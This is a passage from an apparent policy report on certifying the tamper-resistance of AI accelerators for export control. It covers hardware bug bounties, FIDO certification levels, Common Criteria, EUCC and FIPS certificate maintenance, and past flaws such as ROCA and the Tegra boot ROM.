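In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 to anyone who could defeat its new encryption software by measuring the chip's power use. Nobody had succeeded after almost six months, so the company switched off some of the protections and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). No result from the extended contest appears to be public yet. The prize may have gone unclaimed because the software is strong, or because, as one reader commented on the announcement, the bounty was far too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

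### DARPA's bounty on experimental processors

In 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a larger bounty called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). It targeted experimental processors meant to stop attackers from exploiting flaws in the software running on them. The processors were designed by teams from the University of Michigan, MIT, Lockheed Martin, and a partnership between Cambridge and the research institute SRI. They ran on programmable chips in Amazon's cloud, and the design teams loaded the processors with deliberately flawed software. Participants were vetted researchers from Synack, a security company. DARPA (2020) reported that more than 500 people had registered for an open qualifying round and that 24 had earned a fast track to joining Synack's researchers.

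DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the three-month contest and found ten flaws, seven rated critical and three high. Most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the hardware, firmware and operating system, so a certificate that covered only one of these might have missed them. The design teams fixed four of the ten during the contest, and the researchers confirmed the fixes.

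These totals come to one flaw for every 1,300 hours of work. The average researcher spent only about 22 hours, although some probably spent far longer, while Muench spent several months on one chip. DARPA concluded that the contest had proved the value of the designs, which seems too strong given how little time the average participant spent.

Nobody broke Morpheus, the Michigan design. IEEE Spectrum's *Morpheus Turns a CPU Into a Rubik's Cube to Defeat Hackers* reported that 580 researchers spent 13,000 hours trying to break it, but those hours covered all seven designs. University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021) says that Morpheus was the second most popular target. With an equal share, it would have received about 1,860 hours. If it were as easy to break as the average design, researchers would be expected to find 1.4 flaws in that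 time, and the chance of finding none would be about 24%. With twice as many hours, that chance would be about 6%. Without the hours for each design, a regulator couldn't tell whether Morpheus was unusually strong or just lucky.

The terms also favoured Morpheus. Participants could attack only the software layer, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty*, and only over the internet. Morpheus re-encrypts some of its internal data many times a second, so anything an attacker learns soon becomes outdated. Todd Austin, who led the design, told IEEE Spectrum that faster changes force an attacker to be physically closer to the machine, but an evader who owns the chip already has that proximity. Austin also said he considers Morpheus hackable, though very hard to hack.

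### Why counts of flaws mislead

The number of reported flaws depends partly on how much researchers can earn by looking for them. Suppose, hypothetically, that vendors G and H each run a bounty on a $30,000 accelerator, and finding an attack ruins four chips of either type. If G gives researchers free samples and H doesn't, finding an attack on H's chip costs researchers $120,000 more in hardware, so H may receive fewer reports even if its chip is no harder to defeat.

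| | Vendor G | Vendor H |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and equipment to find an attack | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Four ruined chips | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Researcher's cost after any free samples | $150,000 | $170,000 |
| Reward | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Researcher's profit | $50,000 | –$70,000 |

Researchers would attack G's chip and leave H's alone. G's chip would then have a published flaw and H's would not, even though an evader could find an attack on H's chip for $100,000 less. Sample prices mattered much less in the RP2350 challenge because a board with the chip costs a few dollars.

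Differences in documentation and researchers' interest can also distort the counts. A vendor that publishes its firmware makes its chips easier to study and will probably receive more reports. Researchers may also prefer Nvidia's chips because they know them better, or because breaking one would make them better known.

A bounty also provides no evidence about attacks it doesn't pay for. AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their security claims for server processors. If an accelerator bounty did the same, a researcher who extracted a signing key by physically attacking a chip they owned would earn nothing. A regulator comparing bounties would have to check whether each vendor pays for physical attacks, whether the root of trust is in scope, and whether researchers may publish their results.

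Some successful attackers will sell their attacks elsewhere instead of claiming a bounty. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by AISLE, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, puts top prices for serious exploits at $7 million to $9 million, up from $1.5 million in 2016. These prices are only a rough guide because they are for the most valuable attacks of any kind, and an attack that needs physical access would probably sell for much less. But a ring that paid $2 million for an attack and used it on 10,000 chips would add only $200 to the cost of each, so it could easily outbid a $100,000 bounty. A state that developed an attack in its own laboratory would neither sell nor report it.

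A flaw can go unreported even when everyone involved is looking hard. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) describes a bug that no team found in a hardware competition. The researchers then used it to take over the system remotely, with software alone.

### A contest on equal terms

A comparative contest could reduce most of these distortions. It would open on the same day for every vendor's current accelerator, with the same goals, documents and prizes. The amounts here are illustrative:

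| Result | Prize for each vendor's chip |
|---|---|
| A first break: make a genuine chip sign a false location or meter total, or extract its signing key | Starts at $250,000 and rises by $250,000 a month to $5 million |
| A cheap repeatable break: do the same to ten fresh chips for under $1,000 each, including labour and ruined chips | A further $1 million |
| A partial result that the judges consider a real weakness | $25,000 |

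In the evader's cost model, which uses invented figures, finding an attack costs $20 million for vendor A's chip and $2 million for vendor B's. An ordinary $100,000 bounty would go unclaimed for both, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that the chips were equally strong. The rising prize would reach $2 million after seven months, so somebody might well break B's chip soon after, while A's prize would probably stay unclaimed at $5 million. The repeatable prize would also show a difference, because applying the attack costs $300 a chip for B and $3,000 for A.

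Ten fresh chips are enough to stop an entrant from winning with one lucky success, but too few to measure reliability precisely. If an attack succeeded on all ten, its true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. The organisers should choose the chips, watch the attempts and record the cost of each success, not just whether it was under $1,000.

Vendors could supply rejected chips as free samples, as they could for a laboratory. This would also address Ozment's worry about software, that some people would sign up as testers just to get a free copy. US export rules would prevent organisers from sending accelerators to researchers in some countries, and Raspberry Pi's contest rules excluded residents of Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. Inviting foreign researchers to use the chips at a laboratory in an allied country would help, but the contest would still miss some of the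 people most likely to work for a state evader.

Entrants should also divide their time fairly evenly between the vendors. The organisers could assign each team a starting chip at random, pay the team a modest fee for its first 200 hours and publish the total hours spent on each chip. DARPA (2021) open-sourced FETT's platform for testing processors remotely. Organisers could adapt it for the firmware part of a contest, but physical attacks would still need real chips.

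Entrants also have to trust the organisers. Ozment recommends that an independent third party verify the attacks and hold the prize money in escrow, so that a vendor can't refuse to pay by claiming that it already knew about a flaw. Raspberry Pi used three judges, including an independent one who had the deciding vote. In a contest between vendors, no judge should work for any of the vendors. Large prizes would tempt a vendor's engineer to plant a flaw and tell a friend, so the organisers should bar employees and their families, as Raspberry Pi did, and investigate flaws that look deliberate.

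Winners would report their attacks to the vendor and the regulator immediately, and could publish them after a period that is the same for every vendor, perhaps six months. A winner might still sell the attack in the meantime. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if someone exploits the flaw before there is a fix. This would do little to protect a location check, because a successful deception would go undetected.

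With five vendors, offering one first-break prize for each at the $5 million maximum would cost $25 million, and the repeatable prizes could add $5 million. Organisers would also need a fixed total budget, since several different attacks on one chip could each qualify for a prize. They would get back any unclaimed prize money.

### What a contest adds to a laboratory's report

The price of a successful attack would help a regulator check the laboratory's cost estimates. If the laboratory thought finding an attack on accelerator X would cost $10 million, and an outside team found one for a $500,000 prize, the laboratory would have to explain the gap or revise its score. The team might have worked partly for fame, but it would be hard to explain a twentyfold difference that way.

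A contest also brings in people who search differently from the laboratory. In the RP2350 case, the four winning attacks and Hextree's attack all differed. This suggests that more flaws remain, although five attacks are too few for a reliable estimate. A laboratory evaluating an accelerator could compare the flaws it found with those found in a contest, as it would with a second laboratory's findings.

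For each vendor's chip, the report should give the prize, duration, scope, number of teams and hours spent, along with the cost of finding and repeating every successful attack. A regulator could then lower a chip's score after a successful attack, because a state could probably carry out any attack that outsiders can. The regulator should be much more reluctant to raise a score just because no one has won, since a state that had found an attack would not have claimed the prize.

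## Publishing comparable results: the FIDO levels and metadata service

Laboratory reports and contest results help an export officer only if the officer can look up the current result for the exact chip on a licence application. Login devices already have a public system for looking up such results. A FIDO authenticator is a device or program that logs someone in without a password, such as a security key on a key ring or a component of a phone. It holds a secret key for each website and uses it to sign a random number that the website sends. These login credentials are called passkeys.

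Websites have to trust authenticators from dozens of makers without examining any of them. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standards, certifies authenticators and publishes the results in a file that a website's server can read automatically. Shamas (2026), the Alliance's chief marketing officer, reports that there were just over 100 certified products in 2016 and that 75% of people have now enabled at least one passkey.

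### What each level assumes

Every certified authenticator must reach at least Level 1 (L1), and its maker may choose to go higher. The FIDO Alliance's *Security Certification* describes five levels:

| Level | Attacker | Who examines the product | Outside certificates that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Remote attacker using methods that work on many people, such as phishing | The Alliance's own staff | None |
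| L1+ (software only) | Remote attacker targeting the software on a large scale | Accredited laboratory, by testing for vulnerabilities | None |
| L2 | Malware that has taken over the device's operating system | Accredited laboratory, by reviewing documents | None |
| L3 | Someone holding the device who uses probing, basic fault injection or measurements of its emissions | Accredited laboratory, by testing for vulnerabilities | Common Criteria for a secure element (a tamper-resistant chip like a bank card's); GlobalPlatform for a protected area of a processor or for a FIDO secure element |
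| L3+ | Someone holding the device who uses invasive and more advanced methods | Accredited laboratory, by testing for vulnerabilities | Common Criteria or GlobalPlatform for a secure element |

A higher level doesn't always mean more testing. L2 assumes a stronger attacker than L1+, but the laboratory looks for exploitable flaws at L1+ and only reads documents at L2. An L2 certificate also provides no evidence about physical attacks, so an attack like EUCLEAK would not contradict it. For an accelerator, whose owner may be the attacker, only L3 and L3+ are relevant.

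The outside certificates save work at those levels, as composite evaluation does for smartcards, because the maker submits a table that maps FIDO's requirements to the certificate it already has. The scheme then inherits anything the earlier evaluation missed. The FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 3+* lists a certified TPM as one suitable basis for L3+, and TPM-FAIL extracted keys from a certified TPM. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Security Levels*, makers also choose their own laboratory from L2 up and see its report before the Alliance approves it.

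### How a website uses an entry

The list itself is called the metadata service. It works in five steps, which Jack, Lindemann and Ackermann (2025) set out in *FIDO Metadata Service*:

1. The maker gives each model an identifier and supplies the certificates that a website needs to check the model's attestation.
2. The Alliance puts the entries for all models into one file, signs it, gives it the next serial number and states when the next version is due.
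3. The website's server downloads the file and checks the signature. It ignores any file whose number is no higher than that of its stored copy, so nobody can pass off an old list as the current one.
4. When a user registers an authenticator, it sends its model identifier in a signed attestation. The server finds the entry for that model and checks the signature.
5. The server compares the certified level and any warnings in the entry with the website's own rules, then accepts or refuses the device.

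A model's certification level and any security warnings appear in a dated series of status reports. A certification report can give the certificate number, the version of the requirements and the lowest firmware version it covers. Models should start as "not FIDO Certified" and get a separate report for each certification, according to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (2026). Other reports warn that malware can bypass the check on the user, that someone has compromised an attestation key, or that attackers can extract users' keys, remotely or with the device in hand. "Revoked" means that nobody should trust the model for any reason, and websites should refuse new registrations of it. For any other status, each website decides how to respond.

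Login software implements these decisions. StrongKey's *Metadata Service (MDS)* describes a server with a setting for how to handle each status. Shibboleth, another login system, can optionally accept only authenticators that are listed and not revoked. Authenticators send attestations only at registration, so *MDS Validations during Authentication* (Duboucher, 2022) advises websites to check the list about once a day and update the status of devices users have already registered.

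### What the counts show

Token2's *FIDO2 MDS Viewer*, a tool from a company that sells security keys, displays the entries for FIDO2, the current generation of the standard. On 24 May 2026, the number at each level was:

| Level | Entries | Share of entries with a level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 157 | 61% |
| L1+ | 0 | 0% |
| L2 | 101 | 39% |
| L3 | 0 | 0% |
| L3+ | 1 | Under 1% |

About 60 more entries were uncertified, and one was revoked. Four of the uncertified entries have "Level 2 certified" in the product name, perhaps because the certificate belongs to a fifth entry with the same name. The name could mislead a buyer, but not a server that reads the status field.

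Most makers stop at the compulsory level, and almost nobody pays for physical testing. The L2 figure makes demand for higher levels look broader than it is, because about 60 of the 101 entries are variants of Yubico's keys. Among other makers, L1 entries outnumber L2 entries by more than three to one. The Alliance introduced the levels in 2018 with ten certified products, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance introduces multi-level authenticator certification program*, so makers have had eight years to move up.

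The counts are imperfect evidence about incentives. Software can't go above L1+, so some L1 products have little room to improve. Makers don't have to submit entries, so the list can miss products. Biometric Update's *Infineon gains FIDO Level 3 certification on Secora ID V2 platform* reports an L3 certification that doesn't appear among the entries at that level. Even so, accelerator vendors would probably also stop at whatever level the law required, so the legal minimum would have to be strong enough on its own.

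### An entry for an accelerator

An accelerator entry could use the same structure, with the chip's attestation linking it to the list. The verifier would learn the model from the chip's certificate and the firmware version from the signed fingerprint, then find the entry that matches both. Here are entries for X and Y, the invented accelerators that both scored 31 points under the smartcard method:

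| Field | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model and revision | X, revision 2 | Y, revision 1 |
| Firmware | Fingerprint of the tested version | Fingerprint of the tested version |
| Feature tested | Location verification | Location verification |
| Score for finding an attack | 27 | 15 |
| Score for repeating it on each chip | 4 | 16 |
| Estimated cost of finding an attack | $10 million | $500,000 |
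| Estimated labour cost for each further chip | $100 | $15,000 |
| Date testing ended | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| Status | Certified | Certified |

FIDO's list already sets a precedent for separate scores, since the entry for a model with a FIPS 140 certificate gives its physical security level separately from its overall level. The entry for a location check would also need the distance at which deceptions stopped working in the comparative test. A meter would need its own entry, because a chip can have a strong meter and a weak location check.

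Some of FIDO's rules would have to change for accelerators. A FIDO certification applies to later firmware until a new report appears, but an accelerator entry should cover only the firmware whose fingerprints it lists, because new firmware could change how the chip responds to a location challenge. FIDO identifiers also refer to models, and the list can identify an individual device as untrustworthy only if someone knows its secret key. Each accelerator would have its own certificate, so a regulator could revoke one chip's certificate without knowing its key.

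Every accelerator on the list should also support attestation. According to a FIDO Alliance changelog (2026), FIDO's list has allowed entries with an attestation type of "none" since May 2026, and these entries need no certificates for checking the device. A device's presence on that list therefore no longer means that a website can verify it.

### A minimum score for each destination

Suppose an export authority requires everywhere at least 12 points for finding an attack, but varies the minimum for repeating it according to the risk of diversion. A third invented chip, Z, has 13 points for finding an attack and 12 for repeating it.

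| Risk of diversion at the destination | Minimum for finding | Minimum for repeating | Chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 4 | X, Y, Z |
| Medium | 12 | 10 | Y, Z |
| High | 12 | 16 | Y |

A company applies to send 5,000 X chips to a medium-risk country. The officer sees 4 points in the chip's entry where the rule requires 10, and refuses the licence. The same company could send Z, although Z's total is 25 and X's is 31. After export, the authority's server would look up the entry again at every location check, so a change in status would take effect without anyone reopening the licence.

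A smuggler can get around this rule by buying X in a low-risk country and shipping it to a high-risk one. Suppose X and Y perform equally well and both cost $30,000. On the earlier figures for 10,000 chips, an evader would pay $31,100 for each X, including the attack, and $45,050 for each Y. The evader could therefore spend up to $13,950 a chip on smuggling X before buying Y in the high-risk country became cheaper. If smuggling cost nothing, inspectors would have to recover about 31% of the diverted X chips to remove the advantage. The authority should lower the minimum only where inspections can recover a large share of diverted chips.

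### Where the comparison with login keys fails

A FIDO user usually wants the authenticator to work, because a thief who defeats it gets into the user's accounts. The user will report a stolen key and has a reason to install updates. An evader wants the location check to fail, and would welcome a status report that attackers can extract keys from a chip they hold. That status may be a minor worry for someone with a security key in a pocket, but it would be among the most serious for an accelerator.

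A single check at registration is also too weak, because an owner who wants to evade controls could register an untouched chip and tamper with it afterwards. The chip would have to attest with every location reply, as it already would under the proposed location checks.

Even without hostile users, websites can't always rely on what an authenticator reports. William Brown, who wrote software to read FIDO's list, told Open Source Security (2025) that Bitwarden's password manager marked the user as verified without asking for the master password again. Websites that received this signal would have treated the user as checked. Brown gives this as a reason attestation matters, and says banks outside the United States can use the list to enforce device requirements.

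Few other websites seem to use it that way. Replying to Sousa's (2025) *Inquiry on Attestation Certificates and CRL Checks*, Arshad Noor of the login company StrongKey wrote that attestation now mainly serves enterprises and regulated sites. Passkeys that users synchronise through the cloud give websites no attestation. Noor didn't believe anyone had data on how often websites check attestations, so his view is an informed opinion from someone who sells login systems. The FIDO Alliance's *Enhancing Compliance and User Experience with Major Updates* likewise recommends the service especially to regulated industries and organisations with sensitive data.

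Weak demand would matter less for accelerators, because an export authority can make a minimum score a legal condition, while a website that refuses a popular phone loses customers. But the authority would depend on the list working far more than most websites do. Brown complained that the Alliance had changed the list and broken it three times in a year, and that outsiders couldn't easily help because membership is expensive. In August 2026 the Alliance replaced the root certificate behind the list's signature and warned that servers without the new certificate would be unable to validate the list. It added a second certificate at the end of the month to ease the transition. If a faulty update stopped an export authority's server from reading the list, the server might reject every legitimate chip or, if it accepted chips by default, miss the smuggled ones. Verifiers should keep using the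 last valid copy for a fixed period, and the authority should test each new version against their software before release.

### Public or confidential scores

A public list of scores would show evaders which vendor's chip is weakest. It could even increase that vendor's sales instead of embarrassing it as intended, since evaders would use the scores and honest customers would mostly ignore them.

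Keeping the results secret would do little to stop a large evader, however. If it costs $500,000 to study one vendor's chip well enough to estimate how hard it is to defeat, studying five vendors' chips would cost $2.5 million. For an evader with 10,000 chips, that is $250 a chip, less than 1% of a chip's price. An evader with 100 chips would pay $25,000 a chip, so secrecy would protect much better against small smugglers. But evaders could share the results of one study, as they can share an attack.

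Publishing whether a chip passed while keeping its scores confidential is a reasonable compromise. Anyone could see that a chip had met the minimum, which tests it had passed and whether its certificate was still valid. Only licensing officers, allied authorities and the chip's vendor would see the points and the estimated costs. FIDO's levels work somewhat like this, because the public list gives the level but not the points for individual attacks.

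The compromise works less well if the pass mark depends on the destination. Anyone who knew the three minimums above and saw where each chip could go would learn that X scored 4 to 9 points for repeating an attack, Z scored 10 to 15, and Y at least 16. The authority couldn't keep the permitted destinations secret for long, because exporters would need to know them. A single pass mark would reveal less, but it would have to be high enough for the riskiest destination, so some vendors might be unable to sell even to well-inspected data centres in allied countries.

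Status reports can also reveal too much. If the authority announced that attackers could cheaply repeat an attack on X, evaders would know which chips to buy second-hand. The authority could instead mark X as "not accepted" and give the reason only to the vendor and other authorities. Honest owners of X would still need to know quickly, because their chips would start failing checks.

Confidential scores make it harder for outsiders to notice a lenient laboratory or an authority that favours a domestic vendor. The authority could reduce this risk by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each full report, after adding a long random number to the report so that nobody could find the score by trying every possible value. It could release the report only once few of the chips were still worth smuggling, which could be years after the vendor stopped selling them. Anyone could then confirm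 that nobody had altered the report. Before the release, an independent auditor with access to the reports could check whether the authority had applied the same pass mark to every vendor.

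## Keeping certificates valid after updates and new flaws

A list entry that covers only the tested firmware stops matching a vendor's chips as soon as the chips are updated. For any product certified under the European Commission's EUCC regulation, the vendor may cite the certificate in sales only if the product is strictly identical to the one the laboratory examined. But a vendor that never changes its firmware leaves known flaws unfixed. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes leave a certificate valid, and how long chips may run an old version with a known flaw or a new version that nobody has tested.

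### Changes and expiry under Common Criteria

CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), a set of rules from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), provides three procedures:

- Maintenance is for minor changes, which do not reduce the assurance. The vendor analyses the impact of the change, and if the certification body agrees, it adds the new version to the existing certificate. A laboratory normally does no new testing. Maintenance can generally continue for two years after certification.
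- Re-evaluation is for major changes. A laboratory examines the changed product, reusing earlier results that still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate.
- Re-assessment is for a product that has not changed while attacks have improved. The original laboratory repeats its search for vulnerabilities using current methods.

Whether a bug fix counts as a minor or major change depends partly on how closely the evaluators examined the product the first time. At EAL1 they do not read source code, so CCDB gives a change to the code as an example of a minor change. At EAL4 they read the code, and the same fix is more likely to need re-evaluation. A vendor with a weaker certificate can therefore keep it valid more cheaply.

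Maintenance provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation. Two chips could both have valid certificates even if a laboratory re-assessed one last month and last attacked the other two years ago. If re-assessment finds that a product no longer reaches its original AVA_VAN grade, the vendor keeps the certificate if it publishes the report, which shows the lower grade, and loses the certificate if it keeps the report private. An export officer would therefore have to check the latest grade as well as the certificate.

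Certificates had no expiry date until June 2019, and now last five years by default. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) explains that this period is administrative. A certificate's technical validity applies only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict how attacks will improve.

### Patches and suspension under EUCC

EUCC certificates also last at most five years unless a national authority approves more. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme, gives the repair of an exploitable flaw as an example of a major change, so it should lead to re-evaluation. If vendors had to wait for the result, customers could be exposed for months. EUCC therefore lets a vendor have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product, and then treats patches differently according to what they change:

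| What the patch changes | What the vendor does within five working days | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Only parts outside the target of evaluation | Reports the patch to the certification body | None |
| A minor detail agreed in advance | Sends the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body decides on an updated version |
| A confirmed flaw with critical effects | Sends the patch for re-evaluation, but may install it meanwhile | Certification work follows installation |

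The last row is the best model for accelerators, because owners get the repair quickly and a laboratory still examines it.

A vendor that learns of a possible flaw has to analyse its impact, if necessary by calculating attack potential. If exploiting the flaw takes more attack potential than the certified grade covers, the flaw is "residual" and the certificate stands. If the flaw is not residual, the certification body reviews the certificate if the vendor can repair the flaw, and must withdraw the certificate if the vendor can't. Two vendors with the same flaw could therefore end up with different results, for example if only one can repair it.

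A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and a national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. A suspended certificate is still formally valid, so an export rule that required only a valid certificate would not stop shipments during a suspension. The rule should require the status "in force", and ENISA publishes the status of every certificate.

### FIPS 140 and federal cloud services

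A FIPS 140 validation also covers only particular versions of a module. Vaughan (2024), in *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53*, quotes NIST's position that unvalidated cryptography provides no protection, so the data counts as unprotected plaintext. Taken literally, this means that when a vendor repairs a validated module, the module has no recognised protection until the FIPS 140 programme validates the repair.

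Vendors do not need a new validation for every change. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) lists twelve kinds of submission, including one for fixing publicly listed vulnerabilities. According to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), NIST waived its fee for these fixes under FIPS 140-2, the laboratory repeated only the relevant tests, and the certificate kept its old expiry date. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had changed, the vendor needed a new validation.

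A module stays on the programme's active list for five years and then moves to a historical list (NIST, 2022). The programme still supports the use of FIPS 140-2 modules on the historical list in existing systems, according to atsec's *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2022). If the programme revokes a module, agencies have to stop using it. An export authority could copy these three statuses. Active chips could go to new customers, historical chips could stay where they are, and revoked chips would fail their checks.

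FedRAMP, which reviews cloud services for US federal agencies, has moved away from NIST's strict position. In its January 2025 policy, it generally prefers a patched but unvalidated module to a validated one with a known flaw, with exceptions such as a flaw that the provider already blocks by other means (FedRAMP, 2025). Providers must update promptly if a new version would remove a known flaw, and must keep evidence that they submitted each major version for validation within six months of its release. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), a set of rules launched in June 2026, keeps this approach. Even in the strictest of its four classes, a provider may use not-yet-validated updates to a module with an active validation.

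An export authority could do the same, but with a much shorter deadline, because an evader would not report an update that accidentally weakened a location check.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University found the ROCA flaw in Infineon's code for generating RSA keys, which are commonly used for signing and encryption. The code left a pattern in the keys that let anyone calculate a secret key from its public key, which owners share freely, without touching the chip. Infineon had supplied the code since at least 2012, in chips with high-level Common Criteria certificates and in modules validated under FIPS 140-2.

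The researchers estimated that finding a secret key on rented computers would cost at most about $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. If accelerators had the same flaw, an evader would need only their attestation certificates to find the keys. Defeating a $30,000 chip could then cost more than the chip if it used the longer key, but almost nothing if it used the shorter one.

About 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to sign documents and log in to public services, contained the faulty code. The researchers had told Infineon in February 2017, but Estonia learned of the problem only at the end of August. It restricted access to its public directory of keys, prepared a repair, and suspended the affected certificates on the night of 3 November, about nine weeks after learning of the problem.

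Cardholders could renew at a government office, or at home with a card reader and the state's software. The card generated new keys using elliptic-curve cryptography, which did not depend on the faulty code, and the state issued new certificates for them. The state revoked the certificates of cards not renewed by the end of March 2018.

Estonia could do this because the cards already supported a second kind of cryptography and had a protected way to install new keys. Cardholders also had a reason to cooperate, since their cards would otherwise stop working online. An accelerator's owner would have a similar reason only if a chip without new keys failed its location checks and the failure had consequences.

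EUCC now requires a vendor to warn the makers of composite products about a flaw that affects them. It sets no deadline for the warning, so the Estonian delay of several months could happen again. An accelerator scheme should set one, especially if several vendors share a root-of-trust design.

### Flaws in code that cannot change

A remote repair is impossible if the flaw is in code that the chip can't replace. A processor starts by running the boot ROM, a small program built into its circuits at the factory, which checks the signature on the next program. In April 2018, researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra processors, including the one in the Nintendo Switch games console. Someone with physical access to a console could use the flaw to get past the signature check and run their own software. Nvidia could fix processors still at the factory, but not those in the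 more than 15 million consoles already sold.

The same flaw can therefore be temporary on one vendor's chip and permanent on another's. Suppose two hypothetical chips, M and N, use the same open root-of-trust design and each cost $5,000 to defeat at launch. M stores the design's code in firmware, and N stores it in boot ROM. Someone then publishes an attack that exploits a flaw in that code and costs $100 per chip. M's vendor fixes the flaw within two months, and the cost of defeating M returns to $5,000. The cost for N stays at $100 for as long as the chip is in use, so an evader with 10,000 N chips would pay $1 million to defeat them instead of $50 million.

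Permanent code has an advantage too, because someone who stole the vendor's update-signing key could replace M's code but not N's. A sensible design would keep the permanent part very small, and evaluators would examine it most closely, perhaps with machine-checked proofs. The certificate should list which parts the vendor can update, because two chips with equal scores may differ in whether the next flaw can be fixed.

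### What a repairable accelerator needs

A chip has to reject unsigned firmware, or an evader could write their own location check. It also has to refuse older firmware, as Robert Buhren, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert showed in 2019 with AMD's first generation of Epyc server processors. AMD had already repaired the flaws that let them extract a processor's attestation keys, but the processor still accepted the old firmware because AMD had signed it. Whoever controlled the server could reinstall the old version, extract the keys, and forge attestations for a repaired machine.

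Chips usually prevent a return to older firmware with a counter made of fuses, which they can burn but never restore. After each security update the chip burns another fuse, and it refuses firmware whose number is lower than the number of burned fuses. With 64 fuses and four security updates a year, the counter would last 16 years. But an owner can't go back to the previous firmware if an update malfunctions.

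Fuses don't force anyone to install an update, so an evader could leave a chip on flawed firmware. The verifier therefore also has to reject attestations from versions with known flaws. The security-component profile treats flaw-repair procedures as optional, according to the evaluation activities published by the Dedicated Security Component iTC. A governance profile should require them.

An update does not help if an evader has already copied the chip's key. The chip needs a new key, and the old key can't vouch for it, since the evader has that too. Some root-of-trust designs, including Caliptra, avoid this problem by calculating signing keys from a permanent secret and the firmware's fingerprint. In simplified form,

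K = H(S, f)

The boot ROM calculates the signing key from the chip's secret and the firmware's fingerprint, using a one-way function so that nobody can work back from the key to the secret. It hides the secret before the firmware starts. If a flaw in the firmware exposes the signing key, the repaired firmware has a different fingerprint and therefore a new key that the evader can't calculate. The boot ROM certifies the new key with an identity key that the firmware never sees. This protection fails if the flaw is in the boot ROM itself, because the evader may then learn the secret. A spare key of a different type, kept in a separate circuit and never used before, would give the vendor another chance to certify a new key.

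### How resistance declines without a new flaw

A chip can also become easier to defeat because tools get cheaper and more people learn to use them. The smartcard rules allow for this by eventually removing the points for inventing an attack.

AI may speed up the decline. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that leading models could complete long attacks on simulated computer networks. These results are good evidence about the parts of a governance feature that resemble ordinary software, such as accelerator firmware and the servers that check replies, but weak evidence about physical attacks, which take equipment, spare chips and hands-on skill.

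The hardware-specific evidence is narrower. For about a decade, researchers have trained neural networks to recover keys from recordings of a chip's power use, which can reduce the number of recordings or the expertise an attack needs. A person still has to set up the equipment and make the recordings. No AI system appears to have extracted a key from a chip by physical means on its own in a public test.

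X and Y, the two invented accelerators that both scored 31, would probably lose different numbers of points. If AI tools let one expert find the attack on X's firmware in under a week, when it had taken several experts more than a month, X would lose 5 points and drop to 26, in the moderate range. Y might lose a point or two for faster analysis, which would also take it below 31, but it would keep its 16 points for repeating the attack as long as each extraction took weeks of laboratory work.

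AI can also help vendors find and repair flaws, but only where they can install the repair. Better AI tools would therefore widen the gap between M and N.

### A timetable for retests and repairs

The right interval between retests depends on how far a chip exceeds the minimum and how quickly attacks get cheaper. If the cost of finding an attack halves every h years, the chip falls to the minimum after

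T = h × log₂(F / F_min)

F is the laboratory's current estimate of the cost, and F_min is the lowest cost the regulator accepts. If a chip costs $10 million to break and the minimum is $2.5 million, T is two years when the cost halves every year and one year when it halves every six months. Nobody has published a measurement of h for accelerators, but the regulator could estimate it from its own retests. If a laboratory's estimate for the same chip fell from $10 million to $5 million in 18 months, h would be about 1.5 years.

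Until then, retesting firmware every year and physical protections every two years would be a reasonable start. Both CCDB and EUCC give re-assessment to the original laboratory, but the regulator could assign a different laboratory for every second re-assessment.

A full timetable might look like this (the periods are illustrative):

| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
| A vendor learns of a possible flaw | It tells the regulator, and any vendor that shares the design, within five working days |
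| The vendor confirms the flaw | A laboratory estimates the cost of repeating the attack within 14 days |
| The vendor releases a patch | Owners may install it immediately; the laboratory re-evaluates it within 90 days |
| Chips still run the old firmware | They fail checks 30 days after the patch if the attack is cheap to repeat, or 90 days if it is expensive |
| The vendor has no patch after 60 days | It can't export more of the chips |
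| The certificate is five years old | The vendor needs a full re-evaluation to continue exporting |

The grace period should depend on the attack because a longer period helps some evaders much more than others. If an expert needs three weeks to extract each key, 50 experts could finish 50 chips in 30 days and 200 in 90 days. If a technician needs an hour per chip, ten technicians could finish about 1,700 chips in 30 days and 5,100 in 90 days.

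A short grace period is harder on honest owners, who may not want to interrupt a long training run to update their chips. If 95% of 100,000 chips had the update when a 30-day grace period ended, the other 5,000 would fail the next day. The regulator could give an owner more time in exchange for an immediate inspection.

### Chips already exported

Withdrawing a certificate stops new sales but has much less effect on chips that customers already own. A location check only shows where a chip is, so a chip that fails it can go on computing. Withdrawal would not affect smuggled chips that are already disconnected.

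Suppose honest data centres abroad hold 200,000 N chips when the permanent flaw becomes public. If the regulator revoked them all, every chip would fail its checks, and the regulator could no longer tell which chips had moved. It would do better to continue the checks, treat a pass as weak evidence, and rely more on inspections.

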